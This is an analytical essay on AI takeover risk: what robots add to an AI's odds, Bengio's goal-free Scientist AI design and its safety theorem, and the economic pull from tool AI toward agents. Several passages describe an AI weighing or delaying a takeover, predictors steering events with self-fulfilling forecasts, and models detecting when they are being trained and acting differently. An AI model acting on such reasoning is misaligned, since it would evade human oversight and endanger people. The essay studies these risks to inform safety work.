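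Both debaters named signs that would change their minds. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Sales are now growing quickly, though most are not yet for ordinary work. Cotra wanted someone to map AI production from mines to data centres and count each year how many people it still needs. That count would directly measure the dependence on people that restrains an AI takeover, whereas sales of humanoids would miss automation by specialised machines.

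### How much risk robots add

Robots could help an AI take over without adding much to the risk. The post *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* notes that robots could give an AI physical helpers and make it easier to secure data centres. But if a superintelligence already had many other ways to take over, robots might add almost nothing. The post reports hardly any discussion of how large the difference would be. Earlier writers had argued that AI could take over without robots, which is a different question from how much robots would increase the risk.

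If robots change only the chance that an attempt succeeds, the calculation is simple:

added risk = p × (s₁ − s₀)

Here p is the chance that an AI attempts a takeover, s₁ is the chance that the attempt succeeds if capable robots are common, and s₀ is that chance if they are not. If robots also change the chance of an attempt from p₀ to p₁, the added risk is p₁s₁ − p₀s₀. All the numbers in this table are invented.

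| Chance of an attempt | Chance of success without robots | Chance of success with robots | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 4 points |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 0.5 points |
| 10% without robots, 20% with them | 10% | 50% | 9 points |

Robots add the most risk when an AI is capable enough to take over with them but not without them. They add little if the AI would fail even with robots or succeed without them. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could not keep a large rogue deployment running against determined opposition, which puts those agents near the level where even robots would not be enough. Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which can invent its own nanotechnology, would succeed without robots. Razied's weakly superhuman AGI could plausibly need them, which would make the taboo more valuable for the system he had in mind than for a much stronger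 one.

The last row matters because an AI that can plan may decide whether to attempt a takeover partly by how likely it is to succeed. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI faces a much more complicated choice.

Robots could affect an AI's decision to attempt a takeover by raising its chance of success. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 40. Attempting a takeover is its better option only if the chance of success is above 40%. Robots would change its decision if they raised this chance from 10% to 50%, but not if they raised it from 90% to 95%, because the AI would have tried anyway. The prospect of robots could also delay an attempt,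 since an AI that expected much better odds in two years would have a reason to wait. People might discover its intentions in the meantime.

The formula treats all takeovers as equally bad. Someone who considers extinction far worse than living under an AI's rule would give robots more weight, since an AI without robots would need human workers and so have a reason to keep some people alive.

### Lasting safety or a delay

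Restricting robots would lower an AI's chance of taking over only while robots remained scarce, and a capable AI could help end the scarcity. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a powerful AI that has no body but can control existing robots and could in theory design its own. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes a likely sequence in which AI first becomes better than people at AI research, and the resulting systems can learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining step is then to build enough machines for them to operate.

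In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar examine how fast that building could go. They call the paper a rough research note. They expect physical production to speed up later and more slowly than AI research, partly because making millions of robots takes years, and they divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive and companies three times as well organised. The number of manual workers might also double as people who had lost office jobs took up manual work. None of this requires new robots, so a taboo on robots would not prevent it.

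In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Two rough calculations suggest how long the number of robots would take to double at first. In the first, American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their buildings and machines, which implies a doubling time of two years, or perhaps one if AI ran the factories better. The second assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it again to about one. Forethought's main estimate is about a year, but an appendix ends with "a few years". AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double in about a year.

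Growth would then accelerate as experience made robots cheaper. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would rise 512-fold in just over five years. In the third stage, nanotechnology, doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. This is a guess based on how quickly small animals breed.

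These figures let us estimate how long a taboo would delay an AI. If the taboo left the world with 10,000 useful robots instead of 10 million, an AI would start about ten doublings behind. The delay would be about ten years with a constant doubling time of one year, or about two and a half years with a doubling time of three months.

Even ten years may be too long an estimate, because the AI would not have to wait for robots to build robots. In an interview with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested converting car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the shortage of robots would delay growth by several years but not much longer, and that working out which machines to build would add little to the delay.

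A delay of several years could still help if it came before people lost control. Researchers would have more time to find out whether the AI was safe, and a sudden programme of robot building would be much easier to detect than a plan inside a data centre. If the AI had already taken power, the delay would only lengthen the period in which it needed human workers.

The restriction would also have to hold when robots became most profitable. Forethought expects enormous pressure to build them, because they could relieve poverty and hunger and provide new weapons that rival states would compete to develop. People would do much of the early building and could still refuse, but many of them would be working for companies or governments that wanted the robots.

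## Predictors designed to have no goals

Restricting robots would at best delay a dangerous AI, so safety depends heavily on whether anyone can build a capable AI without aims of its own. The most developed attempt is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a system that explains and predicts the world without acting in it. They suggested it could help scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and help researchers build smarter AI safely. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is now developing it.

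Scientist AI is a form of Tool AI, but its designers reject Razied's view that language models are already safe tools. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model can pick up unintended goals both from imitating people in pretraining and from the reward for human approval in RLHF. Giving up RL would remove only the reward, so LawZero wants to train the model to estimate what is true instead of what a person would write next.

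### Separating claims from facts

The design begins with a step called contextualisation, which rewrites the training text to show who said what. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The training data would record that the society said this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are stated as plain facts.

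Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary text predictor trained on it would become more likely to say so. A system trained on the rewritten text would instead learn more about the people who write such pages.

Rewriting alone would produce a good predictor of what people say. To make the system estimate what is true, training adds an unobserved statement for each claim. When a source asserts x, the system must also estimate the probability that x is true, and use x as a possible explanation for the assertion. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain assertions better than habits of speech do. For example, the single fact that a compound is poisonous can explain a laboratory's report, a worker's complaint and a regulator's warning.

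This expectation is an assumption, which they propose to test with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. It looks weakest where nearly all sources make the same mistake, because the simplest explanation for their agreement may be that the sources are right.

### Training towards the posterior

The system's central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing all the data:

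P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and D_n is the set of n training records. P₀ is the prior, a starting set of beliefs that spreads probability over many causal models of the world and favours simpler ones. The training objective J(Q) is zero when the Predictor Q gives the same probabilities as P_n and positive otherwise.

The target is honest only in the sense that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the range of models considered, and not on the effects they will have. The answers can still be wrong if the data are poor.

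No computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so the Predictor only approximates it. The objective has a single best solution, so Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that more computing power should make the system both more accurate and safer. Training starts from random weights rather than an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a random network is very unlikely to have a coherent goal, so the problem is to avoid giving it one during training.

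### Ignoring the consequences of answers

Accuracy is not enough to prevent this, because a forecast can make itself come true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the Predictor's last forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. A Predictor with the goal of getting the marker to position 10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, and the marker would drift to 10.

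Consequence invariance is meant to prevent training from favouring such a Predictor. Under this rule, no part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. Developers can later add a record of what happened to the data for a new training run, but only as one more observation to explain.

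The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be any way of relabelling future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ. In the example, σ can swap left and right. The forecast of a move right from position 5 must then equal the forecast of a move left from position −5. The Predictor that steers towards 10 breaks this rule, since it forecasts a 75% chance of a move right from both positions. One that steers towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the rule excludes some kinds of steering but not all.

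An untrained or half-trained network will almost never satisfy the definition exactly, so the design requires only that the training process treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. Bengio and colleagues admit that this requirement is hard to test from outside and that they have not fully worked out how the formal rule relates to the informal one. The informal rule would also be hard for companies to follow, because trying two versions on customers and keeping the one with better results would break it.

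### One question from start to finish

Suppose a hospital asks whether a new drug damages the liver. All the numbers here are invented.

1. **Marking the sources.** The training data record that the manufacturer called the drug safe in a press release, and that 500 websites repeated this. They also contain, as a plain fact, measurements of raised liver enzymes in some patients.
2. **Estimating the probability.** The prior chance of damage is 20%. The manufacturer would claim safety 95% of the time if the drug were safe and 80% of the time if it were not, so its claim lowers the chance only to 17%. The copied articles add almost nothing. The enzyme measurements are six times as likely if the drug does damage, which raises the chance to 56%. A text predictor might well have repeated the press release.
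3. **Explaining the answer.** A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that could bear on the question, such as "the body turns this drug into a toxic by-product". The Predictor gives that statement a 50% chance, and puts the chance of liver damage at 96% if it is true and 16% if it is false. The average is again 56%, and the hospital can inspect the reasoning.
4. **Checking the effect of answering.** An ordinary program called the scaffold asks whether the figure would still be 56% after its release. It would, because publishing a forecast does not change the drug's chemistry.
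5. **Checking for harm.** The designers have specified a harmful event H, such as a mass poisoning. The scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if the log-odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)), would rise by a set amount α or more. If α is 0.1 and the answer raises the chance of H from 1 in a million to 1.01 in a million, the log-odds rise by 0.01 and the hospital gets its answer. If someone asks whether a certain recipe would produce the by-product in bulk, and answering would double the chance of H, the rise is 0.69 and the scaffold withholds the answer.

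The scaffold also carries out any actions, such as searching for new trials, by rules that people can read and audit. Any goals are therefore supposed to be in readable code and not in the network's weights. New documents go through the marking step before the Predictor can use them.

### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the check for harm in place, would raise the log-odds of H, calculated from the posterior P_n, by more than a limit A_safe compared with never answering anything.

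Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with about the same training loss, J(Q). For every training step t, they prove that

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that the Predictor at step t is dangerous. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are still random. Training can multiply that share within a band by at most C_bad. If at most one Predictor in a trillion was dangerous at first and training multiplied the share by at most a million, the probability would be at most one in a million.

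The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot exceed that product. Showing that the product is small, and that a small product means safety, is harder and takes several assumptions.

| Assumption | Its status |
|---|---|
| Training multiplies the dangerous share in any band by no more than C_bad, and cannot reach Predictors that had no chance of arising at the start | The only premise the proof needs; supported by informal argument |
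| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band at the start | Supported by informal argument; not established for any specific harm |
| The posterior is the only minimum of the training objective, which gives enough weight to questions about harm | A design requirement |
| Training uses only marked text and is consequence-invariant | Design requirements; invariance is hard to test |
| Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer events | Assumed |
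| The posterior recognises the relevant dangers | An open question |
| A system giving the posterior's own answers, with the check for harm, would stay within A_safe | Designers must check this for each use, since many small increases in risk can add up |
| Withholding an answer is the safe option | Fails where silence is dangerous, as in an emergency |
| The scaffold makes every choice by explicit, audited rules | A design requirement |

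Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the first assumption. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. This result requires further assumptions about accuracy: that some model under consideration is correct, that the data contain enough information about the world, that the same causal laws hold in the future, and that the network interprets its questions as people intend them. Unlike the main theorem, it does not cover a Predictor whose training stops early.

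### Why coordinated errors should be rare

A single wrong answer would seldom be enough for a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 important replies for each of 100 users, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

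0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Training could overcome such odds if it rewarded progress towards H, but consequence invariance removes that reward.

The number depends heavily on the errors being independent, which the theorem does not assume. A network uses the same weights for every answer, so one false belief can cause thousands of errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band wrongly treated a certain kind of flattery as harmless, and that was enough to let the chatbot harm its users, about 1% of the band would be dangerous.

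A more careful bound in the paper's appendix takes some account of this. Within a band, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ)

where d is roughly the number of possible questions and dΨ measures how rare harmful patterns of error are. N is the number of such patterns, K_μ allows for an uneven starting distribution, and K measures how well features that guide training, such as gradients, happen to single out dangerous Predictors. Because d is enormous, the last term should dominate. But Ψ can shrink sharply if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can change at little cost in loss, as a false belief about flattery might.

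Researchers could test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by looking for them among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, because random networks almost never predict well, so networks with low loss are hard to sample.

### Objections and limits

One objection is that a network trained for accuracy might still develop hidden goals, as with the mesa-optimisers that worried Razied. Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden goals matter only if they affect the answers, and that a harmful plan would need coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. The Explainer should also make such a plan easier to notice, because its reasons must fit together and improve the predictions. But they accept that a network may contain knowledge that it cannot express in words, so inspecting its explanations is only a partial safeguard.

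The design also does not guarantee that the system will find the moral truth about contested values, although the data can record that someone said "torture is wrong" without settling whether moral claims are true or false. People must choose the harmful event H themselves, and the theorem provides no method for doing so.

The paper sets out what contextualisation must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. Its guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate attacks on the system, groups of interacting Predictors, or any agent built around the Predictor.

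*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about an earlier mathematical result from Bengio's group, argues that such guarantees partly assume what they are meant to establish. The earlier result bounded the true probability of harm, provided that the system considered a correct theory of the world among its candidates. Checking that condition for a system used in every field would mean checking that its picture of the world was adequate, which is much of the original safety problem. The 2026 theorem avoids the assumption by measuring danger with the posterior's own probabilities, but those probabilities may not reflect the real danger. The post also notes that no theorem about training can stop someone from adding a scaffold with goals to the trained system.

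A more favourable assessment, *AI Safety* (2026), treats the Predictor as one layer of protection. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor could forecast the likely effects, and independent tests and operating controls would guard against a mistaken forecast. This role is more realistic than being the only safeguard, because the theorem does not cover unintentional errors.

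### Predictions that change what they predict

Consequence invariance removes a reason for training to produce predictors that exploit the influence of their answers, but the answers still affect events. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer, and a pessimistic one will drive them away. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if announced, though 80% only precariously. Accuracy is therefore no basis for choosing between them, and the choice determines the start-up's chance of success.

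In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen in an imagined world where the AI did not exist or its answer had no effect. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because the founder will in fact read the answer. The 2026 design instead asks the Predictor what would follow from each possible announcement. An answer q to a question about y is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

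where "do" means that the announcement is imposed from outside and gives no evidence about what came before it. Each such question has one correct answer, so the Predictor has nothing to choose. The scaffold chooses among the consistent answers by published rules, for example by taking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. This brings the choice into the open, but whoever writes the rules still influences the founder's future. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

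Heitzig would remove the choice by reporting a range. In his example, the start-up has a 40% chance of success if nobody gets a forecast. Announcing 40% would discourage people and lower the chance to 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and so on until it settled at 10%. If people's reaction to a range always falls within their reactions to the single values in it, his rule reports 10% to 40%. The range stays correct however readers narrow it down, and a formula fixes it in advance. But it leaves out the hopeful answers of 80% and 90%. A variant includes them by reporting 10% to 90%. A designer would still have to choose between the two rules, and even a neutral range could scare off an investor.

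### Competing with systems trained by RL

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that a system that cannot act will be worse at science. Data alone often cannot show whether A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both, and an experiment is the usual way to find out. A commenter replied that simple assumptions help, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The data can also include past experiments. The objection is stronger for new questions, which need new experiments. Bengio and colleagues think the system's probabilities can help people choose those experiments, and that a scaffold can run searches and simulations. This would work, but waiting for people could make the system slower than an agent that ran its own experiments.

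Consequence invariance allows some kinds of reward. For example, a component that chooses which tools to use may be rewarded when its choices make predictions more accurate. But the rule excludes rewarding the Predictor for completing tasks in the world, which is how developers train today's best agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle retain all of a language model's predictive ability, but they have not tested this.

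Bengio now wants to build an agent from the Predictor too. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that a program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve a user's goal without breaking a safety goal, then choose actions based on those estimates. He believes this agent could have the same kind of guarantee. It would be Karnofsky's loop with `execute` as its last line and, like LeCun's planner, it could select harmful actions that its model had wrongly rated as safe. The 2026 theorem does not cover this problem, because the errors would not need to be coordinated. If the Predictor wrongly rated one harmful action in 100,000 as safe, a search through a million harmful actions would find about ten that looked safe. A cautious threshold would help, but it would also block more of the useful actions.

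Wiblin doubted Bengio's hope that Scientist AI would be more capable than current systems, because companies would be investing in it if that were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too absorbed in competition to try a different approach. LawZero published the theory in July, but its theorem is about safety and does not show whether Scientist AI would perform better than current systems.

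### Results so far

The experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal activity. Researchers switched off parts of that activity, or added random noise to it, while a model read one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often answered perfectly. Some developers switch off parts of a network in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. Its behaviour in training would then be a less reliable guide to its behaviour afterwards. This supports LawZero's worry about current models, but it is not evidence for LawZero's solution, because the paper does not test a trained Scientist AI.

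According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' agents. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the new funding, C$300 million in total, will pay for researchers and computing. LawZero (2026) also announced that the chip company Nvidia is donating computing resources for training and testing parts of the system at scale.

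A version as large as the leading models would cost billions, and critics cited by Wiblin fear that it would arrive too late to matter. The guardrail could be useful sooner, because companies could add it to their existing agents without giving up RL.

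## Whether research could be redirected and kept there

LawZero has to compete for money and researchers with companies that already sell agents. A campaign to move AI research from RL to language models would face the same competition. It would have to persuade researchers to switch, and then keep them from switching back when agents turned out to be more useful.

### The cost of waiting for a person

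Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, gives two reasons to expect that research redirected to tool AIs would return to agents. The first is economic. People seldom want advice for its own sake. A driver wants to reach the destination, and a trader wants the profit, not a tip that is good for only a few microseconds. An agent can deliver the result itself without waiting for anyone's approval.

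Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much waiting costs. Suppose that human review takes a share h of the time a job originally needed, and that AI now does the rest s times faster. The whole job then runs

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast as before. However large s becomes, this can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half of the delay in a high-frequency trading system's decisions, so the system can never run more than twice as fast while that person stays. The next table works out the case where review originally took 10% of the time.

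| Speed of the AI's part | Speed of the whole job | Share of time now spent on review | Further gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 10% | 1.1× |
| 10× | 5.3× | 53% | 2.1× |
| 100× | 9.2× | 92% | 12× |
| 1,000× | 9.9× | 99% | 112× |

The last column matters most for the proposal. Dropping review hardly helps when the AI is slow but becomes very tempting as the AI improves, so an agreement to keep people in charge would come under more pressure every year.

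The limit from human review applies to each job separately. A company can hire ten reviewers for ten projects, or have people check a plan instead of every step. Review also adds little delay when other parts of the work are slow. A week of review lengthens a six-year drug trial by about 0.3%. Tool AI should therefore stay in use longer in medicine than in trading or air combat, where being second can mean losing.

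People can also lower the quality of the work. In advanced chess, where players may consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who only approve suggestions also lose the skill they need to notice a bad one.

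### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A tool that learns from a fixed set of data is limited to what its makers collected, while an agent can find the example it would learn most from.

Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the material melts at one temperature. If the system always tests the middle of the remaining range, it can find the melting point to within a degree in ten tests. If it picked the temperatures at random beforehand, it would need a thousand or more. In simple cases like this one, choosing each test based on earlier results can reduce the number of tests needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

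Human data also has gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records contain little about how to recover from them. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then played against itself and reached positions that had not come up in human games. Self-play raised it from professional to superhuman strength.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. The tool's options are thus a subset of the agent's, and the best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best from a smaller one:

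max V(a) over the agent's options ≥ max V(a) over the tool's options

where V(a) is the value of the result. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it plans far enough ahead for its exploration to pay off. Without those assumptions, an agent may meddle where a tool would simply have given the right answer.

The inequality also allows a tie, and Gwern concedes that someone could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent. A bigger limitation here is that V measures success at the task, so an agent can score higher on V while doing harm that V does not measure. The proof therefore predicts what users will choose but gives no reason to think the choice is safe.

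### What the record since 2022 confirms

The economic prediction has held up well. Developers trained language models to act and sold them as agents, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a "quick takeover" by coding agents early that year.

The second argument has a more mixed record. Gwern expected systems that learn only from static data to be brittle outside routine use. Yet pretraining on static text produced models that could write, translate and program before developers added much RL. Gwern had also called RL a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, which fits this order of events. The best models now use both methods. The leading laboratories stopped trying to build pure predictors, so nobody knows how far one would have got with the same money.

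It is also unclear whether people would accept limits on agents, since no government has seriously tried to impose them. Gwern conceded that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together might slow the spread of agents. Some software developers have set their own limits. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examines the AI policies of popular open-source projects and finds that most of them welcome help from AI but largely forbid autonomous agents. But at least one project has dropped its ban on AI-generated contributions and written instructions for coding agents instead.

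A norm against autonomy can therefore exist among people who like AI. But the maintainers of these projects have to clean up after a bad contribution and lose almost nothing by rejecting one, while a company that sells agents has the opposite incentives.

### Changing the order of inventions

The case for redirection rests on differential development, the idea that people should develop technologies that reduce risk faster than those that increase it. The aim is to get the safer technology first, even if nobody can prevent the dangerous one. If capable agents arrived three years after equally capable tools, people could spend that time using the tools for safety research and for fixing insecure software.

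Razied added that capability researchers would change topic much more readily than they would move into safety. This is plausible, because someone who leaves robotics for language models keeps a salary, a publication record and most of their skills. Many researchers did move to language models after 2022, though mainly because language models were producing results and attracting money. They then added RL to those models for the same reasons.

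Razied's comment came out of a wider dispute about whether capability research helps safety at all. Sotala argued that it does, partly from experience of working on AI strategy, where the conclusions kept depending on what AGI would look like, which nobody knew. By then, the deep learning revolution had made it possible for safety researchers to learn from experiments on language models. InstructGPT's confident nonsense gave them an early example of something like deception, and gave capability researchers a commercial reason to work on the problem too. Sotala also feared that postponed capability research would later happen too fast for safety researchers to make use of it.

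One commenter objected that most capability work teaches people very little about how AI functions. The commenter compared it to testing a new engine and learning only that it ran better than expected, when understanding the engine would take thermometers and pressure gauges throughout it. Sotala replied that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet.

Another commenter thought the argument worked only if research now made the arrival of AGI more gradual. If it only made AGI arrive some years earlier, every safety researcher would lose that many years of work. This commenter believed that existing computers were already powerful enough for AGI and that only more capability research was needed.

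A third used invented numbers to illustrate the disagreement, comparing ten years before AGI, with only the last two spent working on the kind of AI that becomes AGI, to six years spent entirely on that kind. If a year of work without the right kind of AI is worth w of a year with it, the first option is worth 8w + 2 and the second is worth 6, so the longer wait is better if w is more than a half. Sotala's experience suggests a low w. Those who thought that much useful safety work could already be done would put it higher, and their case is stronger now that researchers have capable language models to study without building better ones.

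Razied's version avoids part of this dispute because it concerns which capabilities to develop, not how fast. But capabilities are hard to separate. Some safety researchers now want to speed up particular skills, such as philosophical reasoning, so that AI can help with alignment, though reasoning well about questions with no checkable answer would also help AI do capability research. Asking a model to think step by step helped lead to reasoning models trained by RL, although it once looked like a harmless way to get better answers.

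### Better tools make better agents

The same difficulty affects language models as a whole, since better ones also make better language agents and robot policies.

An argument about a "planning overhang" goes further and reverses Razied's advice. The term is modelled on "hardware overhang", a stock of spare computing power that a new kind of AI could use at once. Suppose developers spend ten years improving models that only forecast and plan, and someone then builds a competent agent anyway. The first such agent could get expert plans from its first day, whereas without those models it might have been like a person with little influence and poor judgement, able to do only limited harm. On this argument, if agents are coming whatever anyone does, it may be safer to build them early, while the planners they could consult are still weak.

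This also makes some safety work look less attractive. Making a model's plans more reliable helps its users, but if the plans only reach human level, the work would help a future agent more than it helps people, who can already plan that well.

The argument depends on agents being inevitable and on early agents giving useful warnings without speeding up everything else. Only half of the second condition has been met. METR could study misbehaviour in agents that were still too weak to keep control of much, but coding agents also speed up work on their successors.

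Little overhang has built up so far, because developers have turned each generation of language models into agents soon after training it. The overhang would be largest if a campaign like Razied's succeeded for years and then failed. Differential development is therefore most dangerous when people use the extra time only to build better tools instead of preparing for agents.

### Recent proposals for tool AI

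Recent proposals rely on law more than persuasion. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This definition is broader than Karnofsky's because it includes self-driving cars and today's military AI, which are Agent AI in Karnofsky's sense whenever they act without approval. Countries would permit any tool that met national safety standards, much as they permit drugs and aircraft. They would not permit AGI until its makers could control it and quantify the chance of failure. The standards would also cover the development of AGI that might be uncontrollable.

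Anthony Aguirre makes a more specific proposal in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He argues that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their makers would face strict liability (paying for harm even if they were not at fault) and, in some cases, personal criminal liability. Developers could avoid these liabilities by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Governments would also cap the computing that goes into any model's output at 10^27 arithmetic operations in total and 10^20 per second.

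A passive language model could qualify for the exemption. So could a self-driving car, because it is narrow, though existing vehicle rules would still apply. Liability also gives companies a lasting financial reason to prefer tools, which changing researchers' minds does not. Aguirre concedes in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* that cures for disease would take longer to find, and that tools could give a malicious person something like a loyal team of experts.

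The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts AI systems into tiers by how many of the same three properties they have to a high degree.

| Tier | Strong properties | What a company would need before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | One | A safety audit |
| 2 | Two | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
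| 3 | All three | Mathematical proof that people can control the system |
| 4 | Any, if it exceeds Aguirre's computing caps | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The institute put OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2, as general and intelligent but not autonomous. A robot that does one job without supervision, at less than expert level, would fall in Tier 1. The robot would therefore face lighter rules than o3, which reverses Razied's order of concern. A leading coding agent of 2026 would probably fall in Tier 3. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will never resist being turned off, so the rule for that tier would amount to a ban.

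In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make the proposal closest to Razied's worry about RL. They argue that RL agents, and long-term planning agents more generally, have an incentive to deceive people and resist control, and that tests are unlikely to expose this in a sufficiently capable agent. They would therefore forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

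Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Plan A, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, takes a different approach. Astral Codex Ten explains that the United States and China would track nearly all AI chips, move them to data centres that each side could inspect, and jointly raise a cap on AI capability. They would also confine AI-driven industrial growth to closely monitored zones. Plan A would use huge numbers of highly capable AIs inside the data centres, so its safety depends on containing agents rather than avoiding them.

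None of these proposals makes physical action its main dividing line. The institute's tiers cover robots only as an example of autonomy, and Plan A would put the factories under supervision rather than make them taboo.

### Money and law in robotics

Investors are quickly putting more money into robotics, the direction Razied wanted to close off. Worldwide robotics funding is set to nearly triple in 2026 to $60.7 billion, according to figures from the investment firm F-Prime Capital (Faisal, 2026).

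| Year | Investment in robotics |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $13 billion |
| 2023 | $8.5 billion |
| 2024 | $19.9 billion |
| 2025 | $22.1 billion |
| 2026 (projected) | $60.7 billion |

Investors had already put in $50.7 billion of the 2026 total by the end of September. The data company PitchBook separately counted $33.4 billion for the first half of 2026 and $28.7 billion for all of 2025, according to HeadTopics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る*. The two counts differ for 2025, so they must define the industry differently, but both show a steep rise. PitchBook's figure includes $5 billion for Anduril, a defence company, and about $1 billion for Physical Intelligence, the maker of π∗0.6.

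Governments mostly regulate physical AI one kind of machine at a time. Perlo and colleagues examined the law in the United States, the European Union and Britain, and found the clearest rules for vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. The EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every drone flight, even when the drone navigates itself, though the authorities often accept the pilot's own declaration that a flight is low-risk. The United States has been loosening its rules, for example with an executive order of June 2025 that makes it easier to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

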